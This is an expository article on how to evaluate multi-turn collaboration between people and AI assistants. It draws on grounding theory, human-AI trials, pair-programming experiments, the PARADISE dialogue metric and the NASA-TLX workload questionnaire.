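# Measuring the quality of multi-turn collaboration between people and AI assistants

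## What a task score leaves out

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer requests in ordinary language, such as requests to draft text, analyse data or change code. Work with one often takes several exchanges, in which the person asks, reads the reply, objects to part of it and asks again. A turn is one message or block of actions by one partner before the other responds. A session is all the turns that a person and an assistant spend on one task, from the first request until the product is finished or somebody gives up. Measuring multi-turn collaboration means scoring sessions on how good the product is, how much time and effort it took the person, and how the two partners produced it.

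Most published scores of AI systems cover only part of a collaboration. In a typical benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the system gets a full instruction once and returns an output. A program then compares the output with a stored answer or runs tests on it. The resulting score measures one-shot task success. MMLU, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, supplies the entire question and often allows only a single letter in reply. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software changes, runs tests that the original programmers wrote. Such scoring is quick, and anyone can reuse it on the next model, but it leaves out the work that users often have to do after they get the output. The evaluation group METR (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that AI agents of early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody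 could easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

A session also starts with an incomplete request. The user leaves out some details because they seem obvious and others because they are still undecided, and a first draft can change what the user wants. The blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* attributes part of the neglect of these factors to training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage that uses people's ratings to adjust the model, raters usually judge each response in isolation. The benefit of a clarifying question comes in later turns that these raters don't see, so an immediate answer tends to be rated higher.

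In an invented example, an analyst asks an assistant for a chart of "monthly active customers" without defining "active", which could mean customers who logged in or customers who bought something. In session A, the assistant asks which meaning the analyst intends before drawing the chart. In session B, it guesses wrong, and the analyst discovers the mistake late and has to fix it. The counts are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process.

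| Invented example | Session A: assistant asks first | Session B: assistant guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the user writes | 200 | 900 |
| Tokens the assistant writes | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Quality of the final chart, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

The analyst in session B wrote four and a half times as much and had about four times as much text to read, but scoring only the chart would give both sessions the same score.

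The score of 80 is an outcome measure because it rates what the session produced. The token counts are process measures, which describe how the session went. Researchers can compute process measures from the log, record them through observation or collect them by asking the participants. Here, the token counts approximate how much writing, reading, checking and correcting the user had to do.

Measures of either kind need to be reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives nearly the same result, so two observers who count the corrections in one log should get about the same number. It is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to measure. Token counts are about as reliable as a measure can get, but their validity as a measure of a person's effort is doubtful, because an analyst may spend ten minutes deciding whether a figure looks wrong and then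 type six words.

### Grounding and what it costs

Psychologists of language had an account of what goes wrong in session B long before AI assistants existed. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners and gave both partners the same 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, described the figures in a target order, and the other, the matcher, arranged a shuffled set to match. Each pair did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first gave a long description of somebody skating with two arms stuck out, and by the end said only "the ice skater".

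Practice at describing shapes might explain some of that, but another detail suggests that agreement between the partners also mattered. Within a round, pairs needed fewer words for later figures because fewer candidates remained. This saving shrank from 4.6 words per position in the first round to 0.4 in the sixth, even though the number of candidates fell in the same way each time. By the sixth round, the pairs had names that both partners accepted, and these worked however many figures were left.

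In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define grounding as the process by which partners reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood an utterance well enough for current purposes. It takes a presentation, in which one partner says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it. The evidence may be an acknowledgement ("uh huh"), continued attention, or a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question.

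In session B, a relevant next turn is misleading evidence of understanding. The analyst asks for a chart and gets a finished one, so they have good reason to take it as proof that the assistant understood, and they don't see that the chart uses the mistaken definition.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, under which partners try to minimise the total work they both put into grounding a contribution, from its start to its mutual acceptance. The principle replaced older advice that speakers should produce a complete and well-formed utterance. It often takes less effort overall to say something rough and let the other person ask. On this view the analyst's vague request is sensible, provided that the partner does ask. A benchmark with a complete instruction doesn't test whether the partner would ask, because the benchmark's author has already done the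 specifying.

Clark and Brennan break the effort down into eleven costs, three of which matter most here. Formulation costs, the time and effort of planning and rephrasing an utterance, fall on the speaker. Reception costs fall on the addressee, who must listen or read, and wait. Repair costs, the effort of correcting a misunderstanding or error, fall on both. Repairs usually take the least effort when speakers catch their own mistakes, since a correction by the partner takes extra turns and the speaker still has to accept it. The analyst in session A spends a little effort reading a question and formulating an answer, while the analyst in session B skips this step and later spends much more effort on repairs.

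The principle of least collaborative effort is disputed even for conversation between people. Davies (2006) tested it against competing principles by coding how much effort speakers put into their utterances, and found stronger support for a principle of least *individual* effort. Speakers apparently economised on their own effort rather than the pair's. If that is right, a pair may not settle on the arrangement that takes the least joint effort. The problem is worse with an assistant, because a program can produce 5,000 tokens without fatigue, while reading them takes a person a good deal of effort. Adding the two partners' tokens together, which gives 1,400 for session A and 5,900 for session B, wrongly treats a token as the same amount of effort for both.

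### Solo scores and joint results

One-shot scores could still be a cheap substitute for tests with people if the systems that did best alone also gave people the best results. Researchers have checked this by running both kinds of test on the same tasks.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined themselves as the patient. They then chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups could each consult a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly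 to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Person with AI | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | odds 1.76 times those of the AI users | no significant difference from the AI users |

Odds of that size mean the control group scored no more than about 48% on conditions, which is still far below the models alone but higher than the people who used a model.

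The transcripts show that information was lost in the conversations between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with incomplete information; in 7 of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. It advised the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

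More was lost when users wrote down their answers. The models had named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance from the models' suggestions. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted any list with at least one correct condition as a success and so favoured the models' longer lists.

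The models reached 94.9% when given a complete case description that doctors had drafted and revised. Someone at home with a headache has no such document and has to turn their symptoms into a usable description. The solo test leaves out that part of the task, so its score doesn't justify removing the person. The trial is also limited because its participants were acting, and real fear might make people more or less careful.

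A second experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), used 396 exam questions from MMLU in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It collected answers from people alone, from GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b alone, and from people chatting with one of the two models. When the models could answer only with a single letter, as is standard, their accuracy differed from the joint accuracy of user and model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Across questions, the correlation between free-answer accuracy and joint accuracy was still only 0.45 or 0.46, depending on whether users first tried the question themselves. It would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if both sets of scores had come from the same distribution.

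The gap between models also narrowed when people were involved. GPT-4o's lead over Llama fell from 25 points to 9 or 5. A buyer who looked only at the solo scores would greatly overestimate what GPT-4o adds.

Models scored differently alone than with users because only 34% of the conversations followed the benchmark's script, in which the user copies out the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a user and GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of them. So these failures usually happened because users changed the question, often by leaving out a crucial fact, and less often because they ignored good advice. Conversation also corrected many mistakes. Among users who answered first alone and then with the model, 54% of wrong answers became right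 and 10% of right answers became wrong. With Llama, the joint result beat the model alone on 44% of questions.

ChatBench users fared better than the patients in the medical trial, so the direction of the effect evidently depends on the task. In these experiments, solo scores did not reliably predict joint scores. Even a formula that combined the person's solo accuracy with the model's had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with joint accuracy in ChatBench. The analyst with the chart has more room for misunderstanding, without the fixed question and four answer options that ChatBench users had.

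The models in both experiments date from 2024, and present assistants are far stronger, so the size of these gaps may be out of date. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would close the gap or only make it more visible. A more recent study, *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), had models either do seven work tasks themselves or write guidance for a weaker model that then did them. The best model at doing the work was not the best at assisting on five of the seven tasks, and on three tasks the weaker model did best with no guidance at all. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the help went to a model and a panel of language models judged the results. But it suggests that doing a task and helping with it are separate abilities, even when human inattention plays no part.

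### Testing the pair

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, argue that researchers should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI system solve the task jointly. The project page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, writes the result for a model *i* as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where Y is the performance of the pair, K the budget of tokens or computing power, and L the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's result alone, and setting L to zero gives the model's. These are the solo baselines. The gain from assistance is then fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(0, L), and the partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂L is the improvement that one more minute of human time buys.

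In these terms, sessions A and B have the same Y but different inputs. If the analyst's minutes rise with the tokens, B used more of every input to reach the same score of 80. But two sessions give only two data points. Estimating the function requires many users and repeated tasks, because people differ in skill and patience.

One economic argument for measuring collaboration is that tests that pit machines against people encourage developers to replace people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument even more strongly. A reader who doubts it can still accept the argument about measurement, because even a developer who wants to automate everything has to know what happens when a customer types an incomplete request.

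The serious objection to human studies is that they are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo benchmarks for basic screening, use stand-ins for the human partner during development (such as simulated users, which are language models that play the person), and save real participants for systems close to release. That seems reasonable if somebody checks the stand-ins, and Kulveit and colleagues want process measures checked too. Tested instruments for trust, mental effort and shared awareness already exist, but they rely on surveys, trained observers or people thinking aloud, which no leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries can manage. Measures taken from logs would scale, but a developer needs to know what they measure before training a model to raise them.

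Three older research traditions offer measures to start from. Pair-programming researchers studied whether two programmers at one computer wrote better programs than one working alone, and how many extra hours of labour that took. Team-cognition researchers studied groups such as aircrews and command teams, and tried to measure what knowledge the members shared, whether each knew who held which information, and how the team coordinated when conditions changed. Human-factors researchers studied people operating machines in places such as cockpits and control rooms, and tried to measure the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, and reliance on automation when it was right and when it was wrong.

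## Comparing a pair with its members working alone: the pair-programming experiments

In pair programming, two programmers share one computer. The practice spread around 2000 as part of Extreme Programming, a method of developing software in short cycles with constant testing. Critics objected that it meant paying two people for a job one could do, and researchers tested this by comparing pairs with programmers who worked alone. Their experiments are a natural model for testing whether a person and an AI assistant achieve more together than separately.

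In the standard design, researchers assign programmers at random to work alone or in pairs and give everyone the same tasks. Without random assignment, an advantage for the pairs could reflect the kind of people who like pairing. Bryant, Romero and du Boulay (2008) raise this doubt in *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator* about a much-cited student experiment in which 13 people worked alone and 28 chose to pair. Abler students may have been more willing to pair.

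The experiments score quality, elapsed time and effort separately. Quality might be the share of tests that a program passes. Effort is total person-hours. An hour of pair work counts as two, so a pair saves effort only if it finishes in less than half the solo time. If a programmer alone needs 10 hours for a task and a pair needs 6, the pair finishes 40% sooner but uses 12 person-hours, or 20% more effort.

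The pair may still be worth the money if its program has fewer defects. If the solo programmer later spends three hours fixing mistakes that the pair avoided, the solo version takes 13 person-hours in total and the pair's takes 12. Which arrangement looks cheaper can therefore depend on how long the researchers follow each program.

### What the experiments found

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of the published experiments. Because the experiments used different tasks and scales, it converts each result into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread among participants. Pairing had a small positive effect on quality, a medium positive effect on duration (pairs finished sooner) and a medium negative effect on effort (pairs spent more person-hours). All three effects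 were statistically significant.

The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Part of the variation seemed to come from the tasks. Pairs finished simple tasks faster than individuals but with somewhat lower quality, and they produced better programs on complex tasks but with much more effort. Hannay and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. If that happened here, the true benefits are probably smaller than the pooled estimates.

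The largest experiment tested this interaction directly. For *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007) hired 295 professional Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for a day each. Ninety-nine worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. They made changes to either a simpler or a more complex version of a software system.

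Overall, pairs did not solve the tasks significantly faster or get significantly more of them right, and they spent 84% more effort on correct solutions. Because a pair's effort is twice its elapsed time, this means that pairs took about 92% of the solo time (1.84 divided by 2). The overall figures conceal two different patterns:

| | Correct solutions | Time to a correct solution | Who mainly benefited |
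|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler system | no significant difference | 20% less for pairs | intermediate and senior programmers |
| More complex system | 48% more for pairs | no significant difference | junior programmers |

Even on the simpler system, where pairs took 20% less time, they used 60% more person-hours. That might be acceptable to a manager with a deadline, but probably not to one with a fixed budget. Paying for a second programmer is easier to justify for juniors on the complex system, where it made the difference between a right and a wrong solution.

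Two features of the experiment weaken its conclusions about pairing. First, a course handout from the University of Oslo (2008) lists the 99 solo programmers as participants in an earlier experiment. The consultants were therefore not randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, and differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have affected the comparison. Second, Zieris and Prechelt (2021) point out in *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill* that 93 of the 98 pairs had never paired before, so the experiment mostly measured people's first day of pairing.

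That first day may be unrepresentative. Vanhanen and Lassenius (2005) randomly formed three pair-programming teams and two solo teams and gave each the same project with a budget of 400 hours. The pairs needed considerably more effort than the solo programmers on the first tasks, but little more on later ones. They also wrote code with fewer defects but tested the whole system less carefully, so they delivered products with more defects. Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the study shows that a result on quality can reverse depending on when researchers count defects. Trials of AI assistants have the same two problems, since users take time to learn the tool and errors may surface long after the session.

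### Inside the sessions

The experiments don't explain why some pairs do so much better than others. In the textbook account of pairing, the driver types and thinks about the current line, while the navigator watches for mistakes and thinks about the overall design. If this account were right, an observer could score a session by checking whether each partner kept to their role.

Bryant and colleagues tested the idea in 24 one-hour sessions at four companies, with programmers who had paired commercially for at least six months. They transcribed 14,886 sentences and coded each by its level of abstraction. From lowest to highest, the levels were spelling and syntax, single operations and variables, blocks of the program, links between the program and the real world, and the real-world problem itself. A navigator should talk more than the driver about syntax if acting as a reviewer, and more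 about the higher levels if acting as a strategist.

Neither happened. Only about 14 of the 620 sentences in an average session concerned syntax or spelling, and drivers spoke 47% of these. Drivers and navigators also talked in much the same pattern at the other levels, most often about blocks of the program. Bryant and colleagues propose that the two work as a "tag team", sharing the whole problem, taking turns at the extra burden of typing, and keeping each other informed so that either can take over.

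The coding scheme has limits that affect its reuse. Its "vague" category held 57% of sentences, mostly social remarks, comments on progress or mumbling. A second coder agreed with the first on 77% of sentences (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and most disagreements arose because the second coder didn't know the project well enough. The scheme also covers only what people say, so their thoughts have to be inferred. A reply tends to stay at the level of the remark it answers, so two people could sound alike while thinking about different things.

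Chong and Hurlbutt (2007), in *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, reached the same conclusion by watching two start-up teams for four months. They found no consistent division of labour between driver and navigator apart from typing. When partners had similar expertise, either was about equally likely to raise a strategic question. The programmers still described their work in terms of the two roles, so a questionnaire would have supported the textbook view that drivers and navigators do different work.

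Expertise mattered much more. When one partner knew the code far better, that partner dominated whether or not they had the keyboard, and the other tended to go quiet to avoid holding things up. Between equals, the typist had a subtle advantage because they could carry out the option they preferred, and undoing it usually took more effort than agreeing to it. One team had two keyboards per computer and swapped control constantly, which kept both partners alert. When the team briefly tried a single keyboard, one programmer joked that he now drank coffee and left the work to his partner.

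An AI agent that edits files directly is in the position of the partner at the keyboard for most of the session. If the effect carries over, users will let through small decisions that they would not have made themselves. A log of accepted edits does not show whether the user agreed with an edit or just let it through.

A third group of studies examined what partners learned from each other. Zieris and Prechelt (2021), in *Explaining Pair Programming Session Dynamics from Knowledge Gaps*, analysed 26 recordings of professional sessions at nine companies. They distinguished knowledge of the particular software system from general knowledge of software development. They divided the sessions into episodes, each about one topic that a partner needed to understand. According to teaching slides from the Freie Universität Berlin, partners in an episode can ask, explain, or work out something new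 together or alone.

Pairs first evened out their knowledge of the system, then learned more about it together. Differences in general knowledge hardly hindered them, and they addressed these only after they had dealt with the gaps in their system knowledge. Pairing was especially effective when one partner knew the system and the other had the general knowledge. A user and an AI assistant often start with that combination, because the assistant can draw on wide technical knowledge and the user knows why the system is built the way it is. On this evidence, an early exchange about the system is worthwhile, and a measure that penalises every extra turn would discourage it.

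Zieris and Prechelt also looked for what separates good sessions from bad ones, and named two skills. Togetherness means maintaining a shared understanding of the task, the code and the state of the work. Expediency means balancing quick progress against longer-term aims such as filling a partner's gaps in knowledge. They illustrate the failures with recordings:

- Partners get lost in the weeds when they chase too many side topics. A new employee interrupted an explanation so often that the pair changed topic abruptly twelve times, and an exchange worth 30 seconds took about ten minutes.
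- One partner loses the other by explaining too little. A developer ignored several questions in a row while scrolling through code and then proposed a plan. His partner replied "Yeah, sure", although he had no way of judging it.
- One partner drowns the other by explaining too much. A developer lectured an increasingly annoyed colleague on the reasons for a small change that they had already made.

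Experience did not prevent trouble. The developer who ignored the questions had paired for six years, while the new employee, in his first paired session, later sensibly asked his partner whether an explanation would help. These observations come from four sessions. Zieris and Prechelt identified trouble from signs within the session, such as frustration or irrelevant work, and did not test whether more Togetherness leads to better programs. The patterns describe the process well, but evidence is still needed to link them to outcomes.

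### Replacing one partner with an assistant

All three outcome measures need some adjustment when one partner is a program. Quality changes least, since the same tests can score the product whoever wrote it. Effort changes most, because an assistant's hours are not person-hours. In the invented example, a pair that took 6 hours spent 12 person-hours. A user who takes 6 hours with an assistant spends only 6, plus a computing cost that can be estimated from the number of tokens. Two people save labour only if they finish in under half the time one person would take, but with an assistant almost any saving in the user's time saves labour.

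Working with an AI agent also creates a new way for elapsed time and effort to differ. Two programmers at one keyboard are both busy until the task is done, but a user can leave an agent running for an hour and spend perhaps ten minutes on the task. An experimenter who records only start and finish times will then greatly overestimate the user's effort.

Some of the benefit of pairing came from learning, but when a person works with an assistant, it is mostly the person who learns. A junior programmer who spends a slow week with a senior colleague is more useful the week after. An assistant may retain notes about a project, but an ordinary session does not retrain the underlying model, so the user may have to explain the same system again. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared developers who solved a task in human pairs with developers who worked alone with GitHub Copilot,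 an AI coding assistant. The researchers labelled episodes of knowledge transfer using an extended version of Zieris and Prechelt's framework. Successful episodes were about equally frequent in both groups, so counting them would not have shown that developers examined Copilot's suggestions less critically than those of a human partner.

"Better than working alone" can mean that a pair beats the average individual, or that it beats two people working separately on the same tasks. Suppose programmers each solve half of all tasks alone, with independent successes. A pair that solves 60% of tasks beats the average individual, but two people working separately would solve 75% between them (one minus the one-in-four chance that both fail). Researchers test against this stricter standard by grouping people who worked alone into "nominal pairs" for the analysis. *Task Complexity And Effectiveness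 Of Pair Programming*, a student experiment, compared real pairs with both the better and the weaker member of nominal pairs.

With an assistant, the choice between the standards can decide the verdict, because the partners may differ enormously in ability. Suppose that a person alone scores 60, the AI alone scores 90, and the two together score 80. The person gains 20 points from the assistant, and the AI's result falls by 10 once the person is involved. In the notation of Haupt and Brynjolfsson, where K is computing power and L is human time, the two comparisons are:

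- augmentation = f(K, L) − f(0, L)
- synergy = f(K, L) − max{f(K, 0), f(0, L)}

*The Programmer's Assistant* (2023) defines human-AI synergy in this stricter way, as a team accomplishing more than either party could alone. It cites a survey of papers from 2021 that found mixed results.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI was ahead. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying an image. Tasks that involved creating something had better results, but they supplied only about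 a tenth of the effect sizes.

Those figures are out of date. Most of the experiments predate capable chat assistants, and in many of them the person only accepted or rejected a single recommendation instead of working with the AI over several turns. The distinction between the two standards is still useful because each applies to a different decision. Someone deciding whether to use an assistant should compare the joint result with what the person achieves alone, while someone deciding whether to keep a person involved should compare it with what the AI achieves alone.

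The synergy score can understate an assistant's progress, and can even fall when the assistant has become more useful. Suppose a new model raises the AI's solo result from 90 to 97. If the joint result rises from 80 to 92, the user gains 12 points, but the shortfall against the AI alone shrinks by only 5, from 10 points to 5. If the joint result rises only to 85, the user still gains 5 points, but the shortfall grows to 12.

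### Trials with AI as the partner

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 avoided several weaknesses of the pair-programming experiments. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports on 16 developers working on large projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically taking a couple of hours, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less.

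The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing its output. The finding applies to people who knew their code unusually well and were using early-2025 tools. The gap between measured and believed speed matters more widely, because many companies assess assistants by asking staff how much time they save, and in this trial such a survey would have reported a speedup when AI had slowed the work.

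METR tried to repeat the exercise with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design no longer worked properly. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial would understate AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

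In the raw estimates, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR treated these figures as weak evidence and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. As assistants become routine, fewer developers are willing to work without them, and those who are become less typical, which makes the human solo baseline harder to measure. Pair-programming researchers seldom faced this problem, because programmers were used to working alone.

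METR's trial compared a person with and without an assistant but had no human partners in it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), by Karim Lakhani and co-authors, describes a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble that varied both. Professionals worked on real product-development problems either as individuals or in teams of two, and either with or without AI. Each team combined a research specialist with a commercial one. The working paper of 2025 gives these results for 776 participants, relative to individuals without AI:

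| | Quality of the proposed solution |
|---|---|
| Team of two, no AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 higher |
| Team of two with AI | 0.39 higher |

Crossing the two factors shows how much a human partner adds with and without AI, which neither a pair-programming experiment nor an ordinary AI trial can measure. A partner raised the average score by 0.24 for someone without AI but by only 0.02 for someone who had it. However, teams with AI were the most likely to produce solutions ranked in the top tenth, which matters a good deal to a company that will develop only its best ideas.

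AI also changed the content of the proposals. Without it, research specialists leaned towards technical solutions and commercial specialists towards commercial ones. With it, both produced more balanced proposals, so AI provided some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed. The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it can measure augmentation but not synergy. Participants also worked on the problem for only a day, which is too short for much of the learning that makes long-standing human teams valuable.

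Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) did include both solo baselines in *CentaurEval*, a benchmark first released as HAI-Eval. They designed its programming tasks to need both partners. To make the tasks hard for an AI, they left requirements vague, put information in diagrams or added poorly documented old code. To make them hard for a person in the hour available, they added tedious work and unfamiliar libraries. They kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most one of 20 versions and every other leading model they tried solved at most one of ten.

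Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding agents, then did two tasks alone and two with Copilot. The AI working alone was Claude Sonnet 4. A solution succeeded only if it passed every hidden test, including efficiency tests.

| Tasks passed | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 0.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 0.0% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
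| All | 0.67% | 18.89% | 31.11% |

The joint result beats both baselines, but the near-zero score for AI alone is largely due to how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. With the AI's baseline so low, the better solo partner is always the person, so synergy, normally the stricter test, equals augmentation here, at 12.22 percentage points. The more informative finding is that people did better with Copilot than without it, which the screening did not guarantee, although the design favoured it. They passed 28 of 90 attempts with Copilot and 17 of 90 without it. On the hard tasks, they had seven passes with it and two without.

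The average time also fell, from about 53 minutes to 47. But Luo and colleagues counted every failed attempt as the full 60 minutes, so a higher pass rate lowers the average even if nobody works faster. The time score therefore partly repeats the quality score, an overlap the older experiments tried to avoid by keeping the two separate.

The sessions resembled the "tag team" more than the textbook roles. About half of the participants (51%) said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach suggested by the AI, including 12 of the 15 best performers. Experts who reviewed the logs saw a similar pattern. The best performers may have been better at recognising a good suggestion, so these findings do not show that taking strategic advice from an AI improves results.

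Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. The models they tested date from mid-2025, and coding agents have since improved so much that some templates may no longer need a human partner. Anyone reusing the benchmark would have to rerun the AI-alone condition with a current model. Dropping the tasks this model can solve would keep the AI-alone baseline near zero, but the remaining tasks would represent a shrinking part of programming work.

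## Measuring the user's effort and who carries the work

Person-hours measure how long people worked, but not what they did in that time. One analyst may spend an hour deciding what a chart should show, while another spends an hour looking for an assistant's mistake. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to measure what a session requires of the user and which partner does each part of the work.

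### Weighing success against cost

Builders of spoken enquiry systems faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. One experiment compared two systems that checked what they had heard in different ways. If a traveller asked for a train from Torino to Milano and the system misheard the first city, Agent A would check the city with a separate yes-or-no question. Agent B would ask about the departure time, mention the wrong city in passing and rely on the traveller to object. Agent A completed more enquiries correctly, but its dialogues were about twice as long. The experimenters had no way of deciding which difference mattered more.

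Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, combined success and cost in one score:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, each cᵢ is a cost of the dialogue, and α and the wᵢ are weights. To measure success, researchers list the facts that the user and the system must exchange, such as the two cities and the time of departure, and compare the values at the end of the dialogue with the correct ones. They then correct for lucky matches:

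κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If 79.5% match and 7.9% would match by chance, κ is 0.777. Correcting for chance makes it fairer to compare an easy task that has two possible answers with a harder one that has hundreds.

A cost can be anything a good dialogue should keep low, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time or the number of repairs. N converts each measurement x into a z-score, (x − mean) / standard deviation, which is the number of standard deviations between x and the average across dialogues. Without this step, the size of each term would depend on choices such as whether researchers measured time in seconds or minutes.

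The weights come from the users. They rate their satisfaction after each dialogue, and a regression finds the weights on success and cost that best predict those ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with made-up data for 16 users, which gave

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

The formula left out the total number of utterances because it was closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91). Agent B scored higher overall, even though A had the higher average success (0.83 against 0.66), because A's dialogues averaged 27 repair utterances and B's averaged 10. Researchers can also apply the formula to part of a dialogue, for instance to compare two ways of correcting a wrong departure city.

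An uncorrected error lowers κ, while a corrected one leaves κ unchanged and adds to the cost. The same distinction applies to an AI assistant. In the invented chart example, the analyst in session B fixed the mistake, so it affected only the cost.

Other parts of PARADISE transfer less easily. κ needs a list of correct values, and no such list exists for a chart or a report. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that even for trains, a system scores no higher on κ for suggesting an express than for suggesting a slow local service. They suggested replacing κ with another measure of success where necessary. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less because chatbots have become too complex for it.

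The fitted weights are a bigger problem. Walker and colleagues warned against applying weights from one task or system to another without checking them. The method also assumes that satisfaction ratings reflect how much effort the dialogue took from the user, and later evidence on AI assistants casts doubt on that.

### Asking users about their workload

PARADISE takes most of its costs from the dialogue itself, which contains no trace of what the user does silently. Human-factors researchers have long dealt with this by asking. Their standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. People fill it in during a task or immediately afterwards, rating six things:

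- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took
- physical demand: how much physical activity it took
- temporal demand: how rushed they felt
- performance: how well they think they did
- effort: how hard they had to work to get there
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

People mean different things by "workload", so the full version also collects weights. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the respondent picks the one that contributes more to workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the respondent picks it.

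Suppose the analyst in session B gives ratings from 0 to 100, where a high performance rating means a poor result:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 65 | 2 | 130 |
| Frustration | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| Total | | 15 | 980 |

The overall workload is 980 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 52.5. The simple average is lower mainly because it counts physical demand as much as the other ratings, though physical demand hardly matters at a desk. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the two versions and found that neither was consistently better. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full version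 because it offers more insight with a reasonable burden on participants.

The separate scales are often more useful than the total because they can point to different problems, which a token count can't distinguish. High temporal demand might mean the assistant is slow and leaves too little time for checking, while high frustration might mean it keeps making the same mistake.

Performance also doesn't always reflect workload. Hart notes that people sometimes perform well only under unacceptable strain, and that watching for rare events can be exhausting even though it looks easy. Someone who spends an afternoon supervising an AI agent in case it goes wrong may find it similarly exhausting, even though the session log would contain hardly any user tokens.

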